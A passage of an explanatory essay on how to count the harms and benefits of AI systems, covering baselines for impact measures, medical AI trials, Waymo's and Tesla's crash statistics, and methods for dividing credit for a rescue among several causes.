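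Researchers disagree about what the baseline should represent. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues wanted it to represent whatever happens by default, even if that is bad, so that the agent is not blamed for events it did not cause. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that it should represent a safe policy. For a car, experts might write a policy that simply follows the road, although writing one takes time and is not always feasible. Lindner and colleagues have the better argument for tallying the harms and benefits of systems in continuous control, because almost any driving saves lives compared with letting go of the wheel.

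For the door, Krakovna and colleagues recommend going back to the baseline of inaction from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close it. Lindner and colleagues answer that this baseline also gives the agent a reason to put the vase back on the belt. They want a baseline that encourages an agent to undo steps it took along the way, such as opening a door, but not the outcome its task was meant to achieve, such as saving a vase, and they conclude that nobody has found one.

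*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) discusses a compromise, which is to compare each stretch of behaviour with doing nothing from the start of that stretch. If the stretch is one shopping trip, closing the door earns no credit. If it is one month, the killing in May counts as a killing. But a rescue and a killing within the same month would still cancel out, and if the system created a danger in one month and removed it in the next, the removal would still look like a rescue.

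The effects of an action are also harder to estimate over longer periods. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment, even a routine action can lead to a very different world than doing nothing would. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. For example, a company that withdraws a service after ten years can leave its customers worse off than if it had never offered it.

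Naming the alternative action helps less than one might expect. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the harm rate of an action a, relative to a named alternative a′, as

Pr(Y_t(a) − Y_t(a′) < 0 | X_t = x),

the probability that someone in state x at time t does worse under a than under a′. This makes the comparison explicit. But x is the state that the person is in at that moment, and the system's earlier actions may have put them there. A tally that compares one action at a time therefore needs a further rule, that a danger which the system created cannot count as one that it averted unless the tally also records its creation.

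### When another system would have done the same

Suppose radiologists working alone find 70 of every 100 tumours in a set of brain scans, program A finds 90, and a rival, program B, finds 88. With A, a hospital finds 20 more tumours per 100 if it would otherwise have relied on its radiologists alone, but only 2 more if it would otherwise have bought B.

The baseline for A therefore shifts as B spreads. If half of A's customers would otherwise use B, the average baseline is 79 tumours and A's contribution is 11. If all of them would, A's contribution falls to 2, even though its accuracy has not changed and the patients are no worse off. B's contribution is negative when compared with A, because B misses 2 more tumours per 100.

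The comparison with radiologists is still the right one for deciding whether hospitals should use such software at all, but it doesn't measure what would be lost if A's maker closed. It also becomes harder to check over time. Once few radiologists read scans unaided, the figure of 70 will come from old studies, and radiologists by then might do better with newer scanners or worse from lack of practice. Waymo's comparison with human drivers could become harder to check for the same reason if driverless cars become common.

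An agent can also excuse a harm by pointing out that someone else would have caused it anyway. Richens and colleagues describe a thief, Alice, who steals $1 from Bob just before a better thief, Eve, can steal $2. Bob is $1 better off than he would have been without Alice, yet most people would say that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues get that answer by holding Eve's behaviour fixed, so that she steals nothing and Bob would have kept his $2. In a second version, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. The causal structure is the same, but here they think the comparison should include what Eve would have done.

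Beckers and colleagues give a military version, in which a drone bombs a refugee camp and kills everyone in it, just as rebels were about to do the same. The refugees would have died either way, but the intuition that the drone harmed them is strong. A tally that compares outcomes with and without the drone would count no deaths as caused by it.

Whichever baseline a publisher chooses, it should use the same one for harms and benefits. A manufacturer might claim credit for every rescue by arguing that nobody would have helped without its system, and excuse every death by arguing that a competitor's system would have caused it too. Each claim could be defensible alone, but the first compares the system with no system and the second compares it with a competitor's, so subtracting total harms from total benefits would not give the system's net effect.

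### What can be fixed in advance

A publisher who chooses the baseline after seeing the results can pick the most flattering one. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this in insurance. An AI agent would pay a charge for each action with consequences outside the software. The charge would equal the estimated risk of the action minus the risk of a "safe default" that the contract names beforehand. The safe default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the one for paying an invoice is preparing the payment for someone to approve.

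Chen also designs the charges so that splitting up an action does not change the total. If Φ(E) is the charge for an accumulated exposure E, the charge for each action is the increase in Φ it causes. Over T actions, these increases add up to Φ(E_T) − Φ(E_0), regardless of the number of steps. A tally with the same property would give the same result for a shopping trip whether the publisher logged it as one action or fifty. The guarantee holds only within a boundary the contract defines, such as one company over a set period, so it would not cover actions that an operator shifted to another company.

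Chen's charge never falls below zero, so an agent would be charged for opening the door and get nothing back for closing it. This removes the reward for averting dangers the agent itself created, but it also gives no credit for real rescues. The charge therefore suits an insurer better than it suits a tally of harms and benefits.

Before counting starts, the publisher of a tally could commit to a baseline, a list of alternative actions, how long each comparison runs, the data for estimating the baseline, and a rule for dangers the system itself creates. An outsider could then check whether the publisher had kept to these commitments.

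Such a commitment prevents selective reporting, but the choices in it still depend on judgements about who owes what to whom. Richens and colleagues compare a doctor who neglects a patient, against clinical guidelines, with a passer-by who has no duty of care. Both do nothing, and the patient dies in each case. Richens and colleagues find harm only in the doctor's case, because they measure the doctor against the treatment that the guidelines require and the passer-by against not treating.

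A version of the objection about the hospital that treats nobody also applies when guidelines are the baseline. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a standard drug, which causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. The formula again gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues would switch the baseline to "no treatment", since the question is now about the drug and not about the doctor's duty. The objection is serious for impact tallies because a company that used its own system's normal behaviour as the baseline could report that the system never harmed anyone.

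## Measuring injuries and deaths avoided

Once the publisher of a tally has chosen a baseline, the number of events avoided comes from a subtraction:

events avoided = events expected under the baseline − events observed.

Most disputes about injuries and deaths avoided are about how analysts estimated the number expected under the baseline. In a randomised trial, the estimate comes from the control group, who were randomly assigned to the baseline. Without a trial, analysts use a benchmark rate and have to show that the people it was calculated from faced similar risks to the people the system affects.

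### Trials of medical AI

Few trials of medical AI have been designed to measure deaths. In April 2024 the cardiologist Eric Topol reported in *when medical ai is lifesaving* that none of the 88 randomised trials he had reviewed had lower mortality as its main goal. Most measured intermediate results, such as whether doctors found more polyps.

The first exception was a trial in Taiwan, reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024). Software read the electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) of 15,965 hospital patients. Physicians of patients in the intervention group received the software's report, with a warning if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of these patients died, compared with 4.3 percent of the control group. If the intervention group had about 8,000 patients, about 344 of them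 would have died at the control group's rate. About 288 died, so the alerts avoided about 56 deaths.

The uncertainty around the estimate of 56 deaths avoided is large. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly deaths occurred in the two groups, was 0.83, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99. Applied to 344 expected deaths, that interval gives a range of about 3 to about 100 deaths avoided. The review *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that several of the trial's authors declared a financial interest in the software. The result also doesn't carry over to every program that reads electrocardiograms. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, a trial of software that looks for a weakly pumping heart, 4.3 percent of patients died with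 the software and 4.5 percent without it, and the hazard ratio was 1.00.

Three larger or more recent trials tested different kinds of software.

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested a program that tracks how often nurses check on a patient and what they write down, because nurses check more often on patients they are worried about. They randomly assigned 37 hospital units in the United States to receive the program's risk score and 37 to work without it. *Nature Medicine* published the results in April 2025.

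Zhang, Ding and Jing (2026), in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, randomised 77 Chinese hospitals with 21,603 stroke patients. The software analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatment. The main outcome was a new vascular event within three months (another stroke, a heart attack or a death from vascular disease).

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model, GPT-4o, in the record system of 16 Kenyan clinics. The model read what clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) typed during a consultation and flagged possible mistakes. The outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, emergency care and missed diagnoses.

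The table applies the subtraction to the raw counts of all four trials.

| Trial | Outcome | Expected | Observed | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart alerts, Taiwan | Deaths within 90 days | about 344 | about 288 | about 56 |
| Nurses' notes, United States | Deaths in hospital | 314 | 181 | 133 |
| Stroke software, China | New vascular events | 436 | 320 | 116 |
| Language model, Kenya | Treatment failures | 95 | 102 | −7 |

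In the American trial, 265 of 27,869 hospital stays in the control group ended in death. At the same rate, the 33,024 stays in the intervention group would have ended in 314 deaths. The actual number was 181, which is 133 fewer. NEJM Journal Watch expresses the difference as a "number needed to treat" of 250, meaning one death avoided for every 250 patients. But random assignment doesn't guarantee identical groups, and Rossetti and colleagues also adjusted for age, other illnesses and time in intensive care. The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.644, which Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports as a reduction of "over 35%". Dividing 181 by 0.644 gives 281 expected deaths, so the adjusted estimate is about 100 deaths avoided, with a confidence interval of about 50 to 160.

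The analysis also followed each patient only to the first bad event, so the 181 and the 265 are patients for whom death came first. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25 percent more likely in the intervention group. Some of these transfers may have saved patients, as the program intended, but if a patient was transferred and then died in intensive care, the death was not counted. Some of the 100 may be such deaths, and a comparison of all deaths in hospital, including those that followed another bad event, would show how many.

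The stroke trial supports a count of about 116 vascular events avoided, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths or disability. Multiplying the 116 events by the usual death rate after a stroke would therefore give an estimate of lives saved that the trial's own data on deaths don't support.

In the Kenyan trial, whether the software appears to have prevented or added treatment failures depends on the adjustment. The raw counts give 7 more failures than expected. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, or about 23 avoided. The trial randomized officers rather than patients, so some clinics had many more patients in one group than the other. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the intervention group and 24 to the control group, so a difference between clinics could look like an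 effect of the software. The adjusted estimate is better, but its interval runs from 61 failures avoided to 5 added, and Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

In all four trials, a person decided what to do with the software's output. The trials compared staff who had the software with staff who didn't, and staff often ignored it. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the Kenyan model's most serious alerts and rated 918 safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed only 195. A system that acted on its own alerts might do more good or more harm than the trials found, so it would need its own trial.

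Even so, a trial gives much stronger evidence than the usual alternative, a before-and-after comparison. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* describes a study that compared high-risk patients in 11 New Jersey hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced an early-warning system. Mortality fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent, a drop of 45 deaths per 1,000 patients. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the odds of death fell by 18 percent, or roughly 33 fewer deaths per 1,000. About a quarter of the apparent effect therefore came from measured differences in how ill the patients were. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the rest came from differences the researchers couldn't measure.

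### Rare harms and one-off actions

No serious adverse event in the Kenyan trial appeared to result from the software, but this is reassuring only about common harms. If the model's advice seriously harmed one patient in 5,000, there would still be a 39 percent chance of seeing no such case among 4,693 patients. When an event has not happened in n cases, a rule of thumb called the rule of three puts the upper limit on its true rate at 3/n. Here that is about one patient in 1,600, or 640 in a million consultations.

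Agweyu and colleagues state that their trial was too small to establish equal safety. In the control group, 17 of 4,654 patients (about 0.37 percent) died or went to hospital. A trial would need nearly 100,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in an outcome that rare, even before accounting for the tendency of patients of the same officer to have similar outcomes. The researchers cite simulations showing that more than 100,000 patients would be needed, and they decided not to extend the trial.

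A faulty software update could give thousands of patients the wrong dose on the same day. The sample size for that kind of failure is the number of updates, so a trial of one version has a sample of one, however many patients it enrols. Trial results also go out of date. The Kenyan clinics used a model from May 2025, and newer models had replaced it by the time the trial came out in June 2026. The paper therefore calls its result a "temporal benchmark".

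A one-off action has no control group. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a chemical plant after a pressure alarm, and the agent's operator reports that it saved the 10 people on shift. The nearest thing to evidence is a class of similar cases. If one in 50 such alarms is followed by an explosion that kills everyone on shift, the expected number of deaths avoided is 10/50, or 0.2. If the temperature was also rising, and one in 5 alarms with rising temperature is followed by such an explosion, the expected number is 2. Both figures describe the policy of shutting down after such alarms, and the choice of class changes the answer tenfold. The operator's figure of 10 would be right only if the explosion had been certain.

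### How Waymo gets 55, 357 and 841

Nobody randomly assigns taxi trips to Waymo or human drivers, so Waymo calculates the expected counts from a benchmark rate. Its tally through June 2026 covers 271.3 million driverless miles and three outcomes. The expected and observed counts below are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Benchmark, per million miles | Expected | Observed | Avoided |
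|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 357 |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 841 |

The three numbers can't be added because the rows overlap: a crash that seriously injures someone also belongs in the last row. The numbers are for crashes, not people. A crash that injures four people counts as one crash, classified by the worst injury, because the federal reports that Waymo uses don't include the number of people hurt.

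Collisions between vehicles at intersections account for 229 of the 357 airbag crashes avoided. The benchmark predicts 241 of these collisions, and Waymo had 12. The reduction in rear-end collisions was smaller, from a predicted 57 to 34.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the observed crashes and the benchmark in the first row. With 3 observed crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for chance to account for the gap. The reliability of the comparison therefore depends mainly on how Waymo built the benchmark.

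A benchmark can count crashes per mile or crashed vehicles per mile. A fleet's own rate always counts crashed vehicles, because each of its vehicles adds both its miles and its crashes. Nationally, police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of 2.1 crashes per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with that figure would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is. Waymo correctly uses a benchmark of crashed vehicles per mile.

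**Location.** Crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city, and a taxi service spends much of its time there. Waymo therefore divides each area into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of its own miles driven there:

benchmark = Σ wᵢ × rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the human rate in cell i and wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles in that cell. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. If the taxis do three quarters of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5. A taxi fleet with a rate of 4 is worse than the first figure and better than the second.

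The adjustment is sensible, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on a few dense areas. San Francisco's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. The San Francisco area has 30 percent of Waymo's miles but accounts for 553 of the 1,024 expected injury crashes and about 498 of the 841 avoided. If San Francisco's benchmark were half as high, the total avoided would fall to about 565. The adjustment also doesn't account for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Waymo acknowledges that crash rates are higher late at night.

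Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle and those in which its vehicle was legally parked. If a Waymo car brakes suddenly and the two cars behind it swerve into each other, that crash is not among the 183. Waymo excludes crashes without contact because police databases don't list an untouched vehicle as part of a crash, so the human benchmark omits them too. The comparison is fair only if driverless cars cause such crashes about as often as human drivers do, and neither dataset can show whether they do.

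A company has to report every injury crash, but drivers often don't report theirs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes to account for this, but not the benchmarks for the other two outcomes, which makes those figures more conservative.

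The estimated number of crashes avoided depends heavily on the correction for underreporting. Waymo's notes give the 32 percent underreporting rate but not how it was applied. If police hear of 68 percent of injury crashes, the right correction is to divide the police figure by 0.68. Removing that correction would lower expected crashes from 1,024 to 696, crashes avoided from 841 to about 513, and the reduction from 82 percent to 74 percent. If Waymo instead multiplied by 1.32, removing the correction would leave about 593 crashes avoided.

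So roughly 330 of the 841 crashes come from a national estimate of how often people don't report crashes, and Waymo says the true share may differ from city to city. But dropping the correction would be unfair to Waymo, because some of its 183 crashes were minor enough that two human drivers would not have reported them.

The count of serious crashes also depends on police records, because Waymo puts a crash in the top row only if a police report confirms the injury. If Waymo can't get the report in time, it marks the crash "unknown", so the count of 3 could rise. If it doubled to 6, the reduction would still be 90 percent.

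All three rows also assume that people would otherwise have driven all 271.3 million miles, but some passengers would have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home. If Waymo's miles replaced only 60 percent as many miles of human driving, the expected number of injury crashes would be 614 and the number avoided 431. Waymo responds that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80 percent to cause a net rise in crashes. This understates its case. With an injury-crash rate at 18 percent of the benchmark, the number avoided would fall to zero only if the share of miles that replaced human driving were as low as 18 percent. The conclusion that Waymo reduced injury crashes is therefore safe, but the estimate of how many it avoided depends on how much human driving it replaced.

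### The Insurance Institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the same federal crash reports but handled unreported crashes in the opposite way, leaving the crash numbers for human drivers unchanged and removing the driverless crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police.

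Federal reporting rules make it hard to compare the crash rates of automated vehicles and human drivers. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Until an amendment in 2025, scraping the underside of a car on the way into a parking lot counted as a crash, while human drivers generally have to report only injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000. The order also doesn't require companies to report mileage. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

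For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers deleted hundreds of duplicate records, then removed crashes off public roads, crashes with the automation switched off and events that weren't crashes, which left 736. They read the written account of each one and judged whether it was serious enough to involve the police. A deployed airbag counted as serious enough, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left did not. Only 22 percent of the 736 met that standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with nobody driving.

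Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and had 64 police-reportable crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. That was 68 percent below the human rate, which must then have been about 4 per million. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance, so about 136 were avoided. Allowing only for chance variation in the number of crashes, the reduction was between about 59 and 75 percent. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81 percent.

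The agreement on injury crashes, 81 percent against Waymo's 82, is good evidence for Waymo's tally because the two estimates cover different periods and handle unreported crashes in opposite ways. The 68 percent may be too low, because the researchers compared crashes that a reasonable person would report with crashes that people did report, and IIHS notes that many drivers don't report crashes they should.

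Much of the gap between 68 and 82 percent comes from the choice of outcome. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early Waymo study that shows the same pattern. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80 percent fewer injury crashes but only 55 percent fewer police-reported ones. A driverless car that obeys the speed limit and watches every direction can avoid most violent collisions, but it can do less about a distracted driver who rolls into it at a red light. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often. In 41 percent of the collisions that Waymo reports, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. The percentage reduction is smaller when the outcome includes more of these minor collisions.

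The figures for single cities suggest that this isn't the whole explanation.

| City | Waymo's tally: injury crashes | IIHS: police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

If minor crashes alone explained the difference, the IIHS figures should be lower everywhere, but they are higher in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Austin's sample was small. San Francisco's result is harder to dismiss because the city supplies more than half of Waymo's avoided injury crashes. The IIHS benchmark there may be too low, because the researchers took human mileage from regional data and may not have given extra weight to the crowded streets where the taxis work. The cars may also have improved after 2024, or Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco may be too high. The published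 percentages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the answer could change the figure of 841 by hundreds.

The IIHS method will not be available for long, because it requires reading every crash account by hand, which Teoh and colleagues call "unsustainable" as fleets grow. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* works without the missing mileage data by comparing only the mix of crash types, so it can include every company that files reports. But the mix of crash types doesn't show how many crashes occurred per mile, so it can't be used to count crashes avoided.

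The age of human-driven cars makes little difference to Waymo's results, although a common objection to comparisons with the average driver is that the average driver has an old car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports on a study of insurance claims that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Compared with all human-driven cars, Waymo's had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injury. Compared with only the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. This implies that the newest cars have about 14 percent fewer property claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general. Those differences are small beside a reduction of 90 percent, but they would make up a large part of a smaller reduction.

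### Tesla's "10 times safer"

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes, but it is not autonomous because a driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In July 2025, Tesla's chief financial officer described a car using FSD as "10x safer".

In 2026, Reuters reported that Tesla's figure came from comparing two different kinds of crashes. Tesla had counted its own crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. The same federal data identify airbag crashes. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, used only airbag crashes for both groups, Teslas with driver assistance went about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle, rather than the ten times Tesla had claimed.

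Tesla revised its method in November 2025 and now claims a factor of seven, but Reuters found that it still compares airbag crashes with towed vehicles. If the same correction applies, seven becomes a little over two. And several other choices push the number up:

- The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8.
- Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the software was on within the last five seconds. Federal rules use 30 seconds.
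- Drivers choose when to switch the software on, and tend to avoid it in complicated traffic.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, adds that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them, and that Tesla publishes no figure for deaths. He also separates the effect of the software from the effect of the car. In Tesla's highway data, the average American vehicle goes 1.5 million miles between major collisions, a Tesla with modern safety features and a person driving goes 5 million, and a Tesla using FSD goes 8.9 million. A Tesla using FSD therefore goes 5.9 times as far as the average vehicle, but a factor of 3.3 comes from the car and only 1.8 from FSD. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might show FSD to be safer or more dangerous than driving without it, and that we can't tell which from Tesla's report.

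Tesla defends the comparison on its website. It considered three federal databases, of which one consists mostly of minor crashes (72 percent involve only property damage) and another covers only deaths. Tesla argues that the third, which covers towed vehicles, is the closest match to its own category of major collisions, and says it kept adjustments to a minimum to avoid introducing bias. This reasonably explains the choice of database, but not why Tesla used all the crashes in it when it could have picked out those in which airbags deployed.

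Tesla's better argument is that the American average hardly matters, because the most direct comparison is between Teslas using FSD and Teslas driven by people, which record crashes in the same way. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, makes this comparison by type of road. Over nearly 2 billion miles in 2025, FSD had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with modern safety features. The breakdown by road matters because 63 percent of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46 percent of manual miles.

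These reductions amount to factors of 1.7 to 3.2, which are much more believable than a factor of ten. The submission lists what the comparison leaves out, including weather, congestion and time of day, and says that readers should not treat the results "as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". The five-second rule adds more bias here. If a driver takes over from FSD in a dangerous situation and crashes ten seconds later, the crash is presumably counted as manual, which makes the FSD crash rate too low and the manual rate too high.

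A trial could remove most of these problems. Tesla could give FSD free for three months to a random half of the owners who don't have it, then compare all crashes in the two groups, whether or not FSD was driving. Drivers could still choose when to use it, but that choice would no longer bias the comparison.

The same company's largest claim is that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year. According to Reuters, this assumes that an FSD-equipped Tesla replaces every vehicle in the United States, including trucks and motorcycles, and that each is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts road deaths in 2018 at 36,560, and preventing six sevenths of them would save about 31,300 lives. Using Koopman's factor of 1.8 instead gives about 16,200. Both figures are for a hypothetical fleet. They also apply a ratio for airbag crashes to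 all road deaths, many of which involve pedestrians and motorcyclists whom no airbag protects.

### Why Waymo does not report deaths alone

People most want to know about deaths, but Waymo's tally combines them with serious injuries. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to give a result for deaths alone, and the calculation supports this.

Human drivers in the United States have had between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*. At that rate, we would expect between 3.0 and 3.8 deaths over 271.3 million miles. The national rate includes rural roads and freeways, so it's only a rough guide to city streets. When events are rare and independent, the probability of seeing none when m are expected is e⁻ᵐ. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would therefore drive 271.3 million miles without a death between 2 and 5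 percent of the time, so even a record of no deaths would be only borderline evidence that a fleet is safer. With one death, the probability of doing at least that well by luck rises to between 11 and 20 percent, which is too high for the record to show that the fleet is safer.

The safer Waymo's cars are, the fewer miles they need to drive to show that their death rate is lower than that of human drivers. If the human rate is 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles and Waymo's true rate is one fifth of that, a statistically significant result becomes likely at about 700 million miles. If Waymo's true rate is half the human one, it takes about 2 billion miles. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo has reported, it would reach 700 million in another two years, or sooner if the fleet grows.

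Combining deaths with serious injuries gives larger counts. It also keeps a system that turns serious injuries into deaths from looking safer, as it would in a count of serious injuries alone. But the combined figure doesn't show how many deaths were avoided. Waymo's 3 crashes in this category could include anywhere from 0 to 3 fatal ones. Since 3 or 4 deaths were expected, Waymo could have saved about 4 lives or none, even though serious crashes as a whole fell by 95 percent. A car that avoids nearly all serious crashes very likely prevents deaths too, but that conclusion is inferred from how crashes work rather than measured.

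Waymo researchers have also used simulation, reconstructing fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and replacing one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the sequence of events, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This method doesn't require hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but reconstructing only crashes that people had can show only the deaths that the software would prevent. It can't show any deaths the software would cause on trips that human drivers finished safely, because the researchers didn't reconstruct those trips.

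## Dividing a death or a rescue among several causes

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers and takes credit for the whole difference in crashes, which is reasonable as long as nobody else claims credit for the same reduction. But several organisations usually contribute to a medical rescue or an airstrike. If each one estimates its effect by comparing what happened with what would have happened without its own part, the estimates often don't sum to the total effect.

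### The "but for" test

The usual test of causation, in law and in everyday life, is whether the outcome would have happened without the action. Suppose a man's heart stops while he is at home alone. His smartwatch sends an alert, a dispatcher sends an ambulance, and the crew restarts his heart. He would have died if any one of the three had failed. By this test, the watch's maker, the dispatch centre and the ambulance service can each truthfully report saving one life. Adding up their reports gives a total of three lives saved, although only one man was in danger.

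Now suppose another company's camera also detects the collapse and sends an alert at the same moment. The dispatcher would have acted on either alert alone, so each company's "but for" claim is zero, even though the man would have died if neither alert had arrived. This is overdetermination, where each of several causes would have been enough to produce the outcome.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a test for such cases called NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares it with definitions of causation from computer science. Under NESS, an action is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome and would not have been enough without that action. The watch's alert, the dispatcher and the crew form one such set, and the camera's alert, the dispatcher and the crew form another. Both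 alerts were therefore causes, but the test doesn't give either one a number that could be added to a tally.

### Two ways to assign credit

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group achieves among its members. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time, credit each with whatever changes when it joins, and average over all the orders in which they could have joined. In symbols, contributor i gets

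φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The sum is over every group S of contributors that excludes i. Here |S| is the number of members of S, n is the total number of contributors, and v(S) is the number of lives saved if only the members of S act.

In the rescue with one alert, the man survives only once the alert, the dispatcher and the crew have all joined, so whoever joins last gets credit for the whole life. The three can join in six orders, and each is last in two of them, so each gets one third of the credit. With two alerts, if we assume the dispatcher and crew are already present, whichever alert joins first gets credit for the whole life and the other adds nothing. Each alert is first in one of the two orders, so each gets one half. In both cases the shares add up to one life.

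Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a different number. Their "degree of responsibility" is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action. In an election that a candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the rescue with one alert, all three contributors have a degree of 1. With two alerts, the watch would have been decisive if the camera had failed, so k is 1 and each alert has a degree of 1/2.

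These degrees add up to 3 in the first rescue, 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the unanimous one, so they are not shares of a fixed total. The table applies all three methods to the rescue with two alerts, this time counting the dispatcher and the crew as contributors.

| Contributor | "But for" | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| Camera | 0 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
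| Dispatcher | 1 | 5/12 | 1 |
| Ambulance crew | 1 | 5/12 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The watch gets 1/12 because it makes a difference only when it joins after the dispatcher and the crew but before the camera. That happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders.

### Why the list of contributors matters

For the same rescue, the watch's Shapley value was 1/2 when the list of contributors included only the two alerts, and 1/12 when it also included the dispatcher and the crew.

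A publisher can take advantage of this by splitting its own contribution into parts. In the rescue with one alert, the watch's maker could list the sensor, the software and the phone connection separately, since all three were necessary. The list would then have five contributors instead of three, and the maker's share of the credit would rise from one third to three fifths. The ambulance service could do the same by listing each paramedic.

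Splitting a necessary contributor into parts doesn't change anyone else's degree of responsibility, but other choices about how to describe the event can. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. A model that records only who threw gives each child a degree of 1/2. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree rises to 1 and Billy's falls to 0. But Suzy's degree of 1 depends on allowing the possibility that Billy throws and misses. If the modeller rules that out because Billy's aim is perfect, her degree goes back to 1/2. The result for the two alerts would similarly depend on whether anyone recorded which one the dispatcher answered.

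### Credit and difference

Even with an agreed list of causes, a system's share of the credit is a poor guide to what would happen without it. Suppose a city has 300 rescues a year like the one with a single alert. Under the Shapley value, the watch's maker gets credit for 100 lives a year. But if the city stopped providing watches and nothing replaced them, 300 more people would die each year.

Suppose all 300 rescues are like the one with two alerts, and we again take the dispatcher and crew for granted. Each alert company gets credit for 150 lives. The city could drop either company without losing anyone, but 300 people would die if it dropped both. In both cities, the credit differs from the number of lives that depend on a single company's product.

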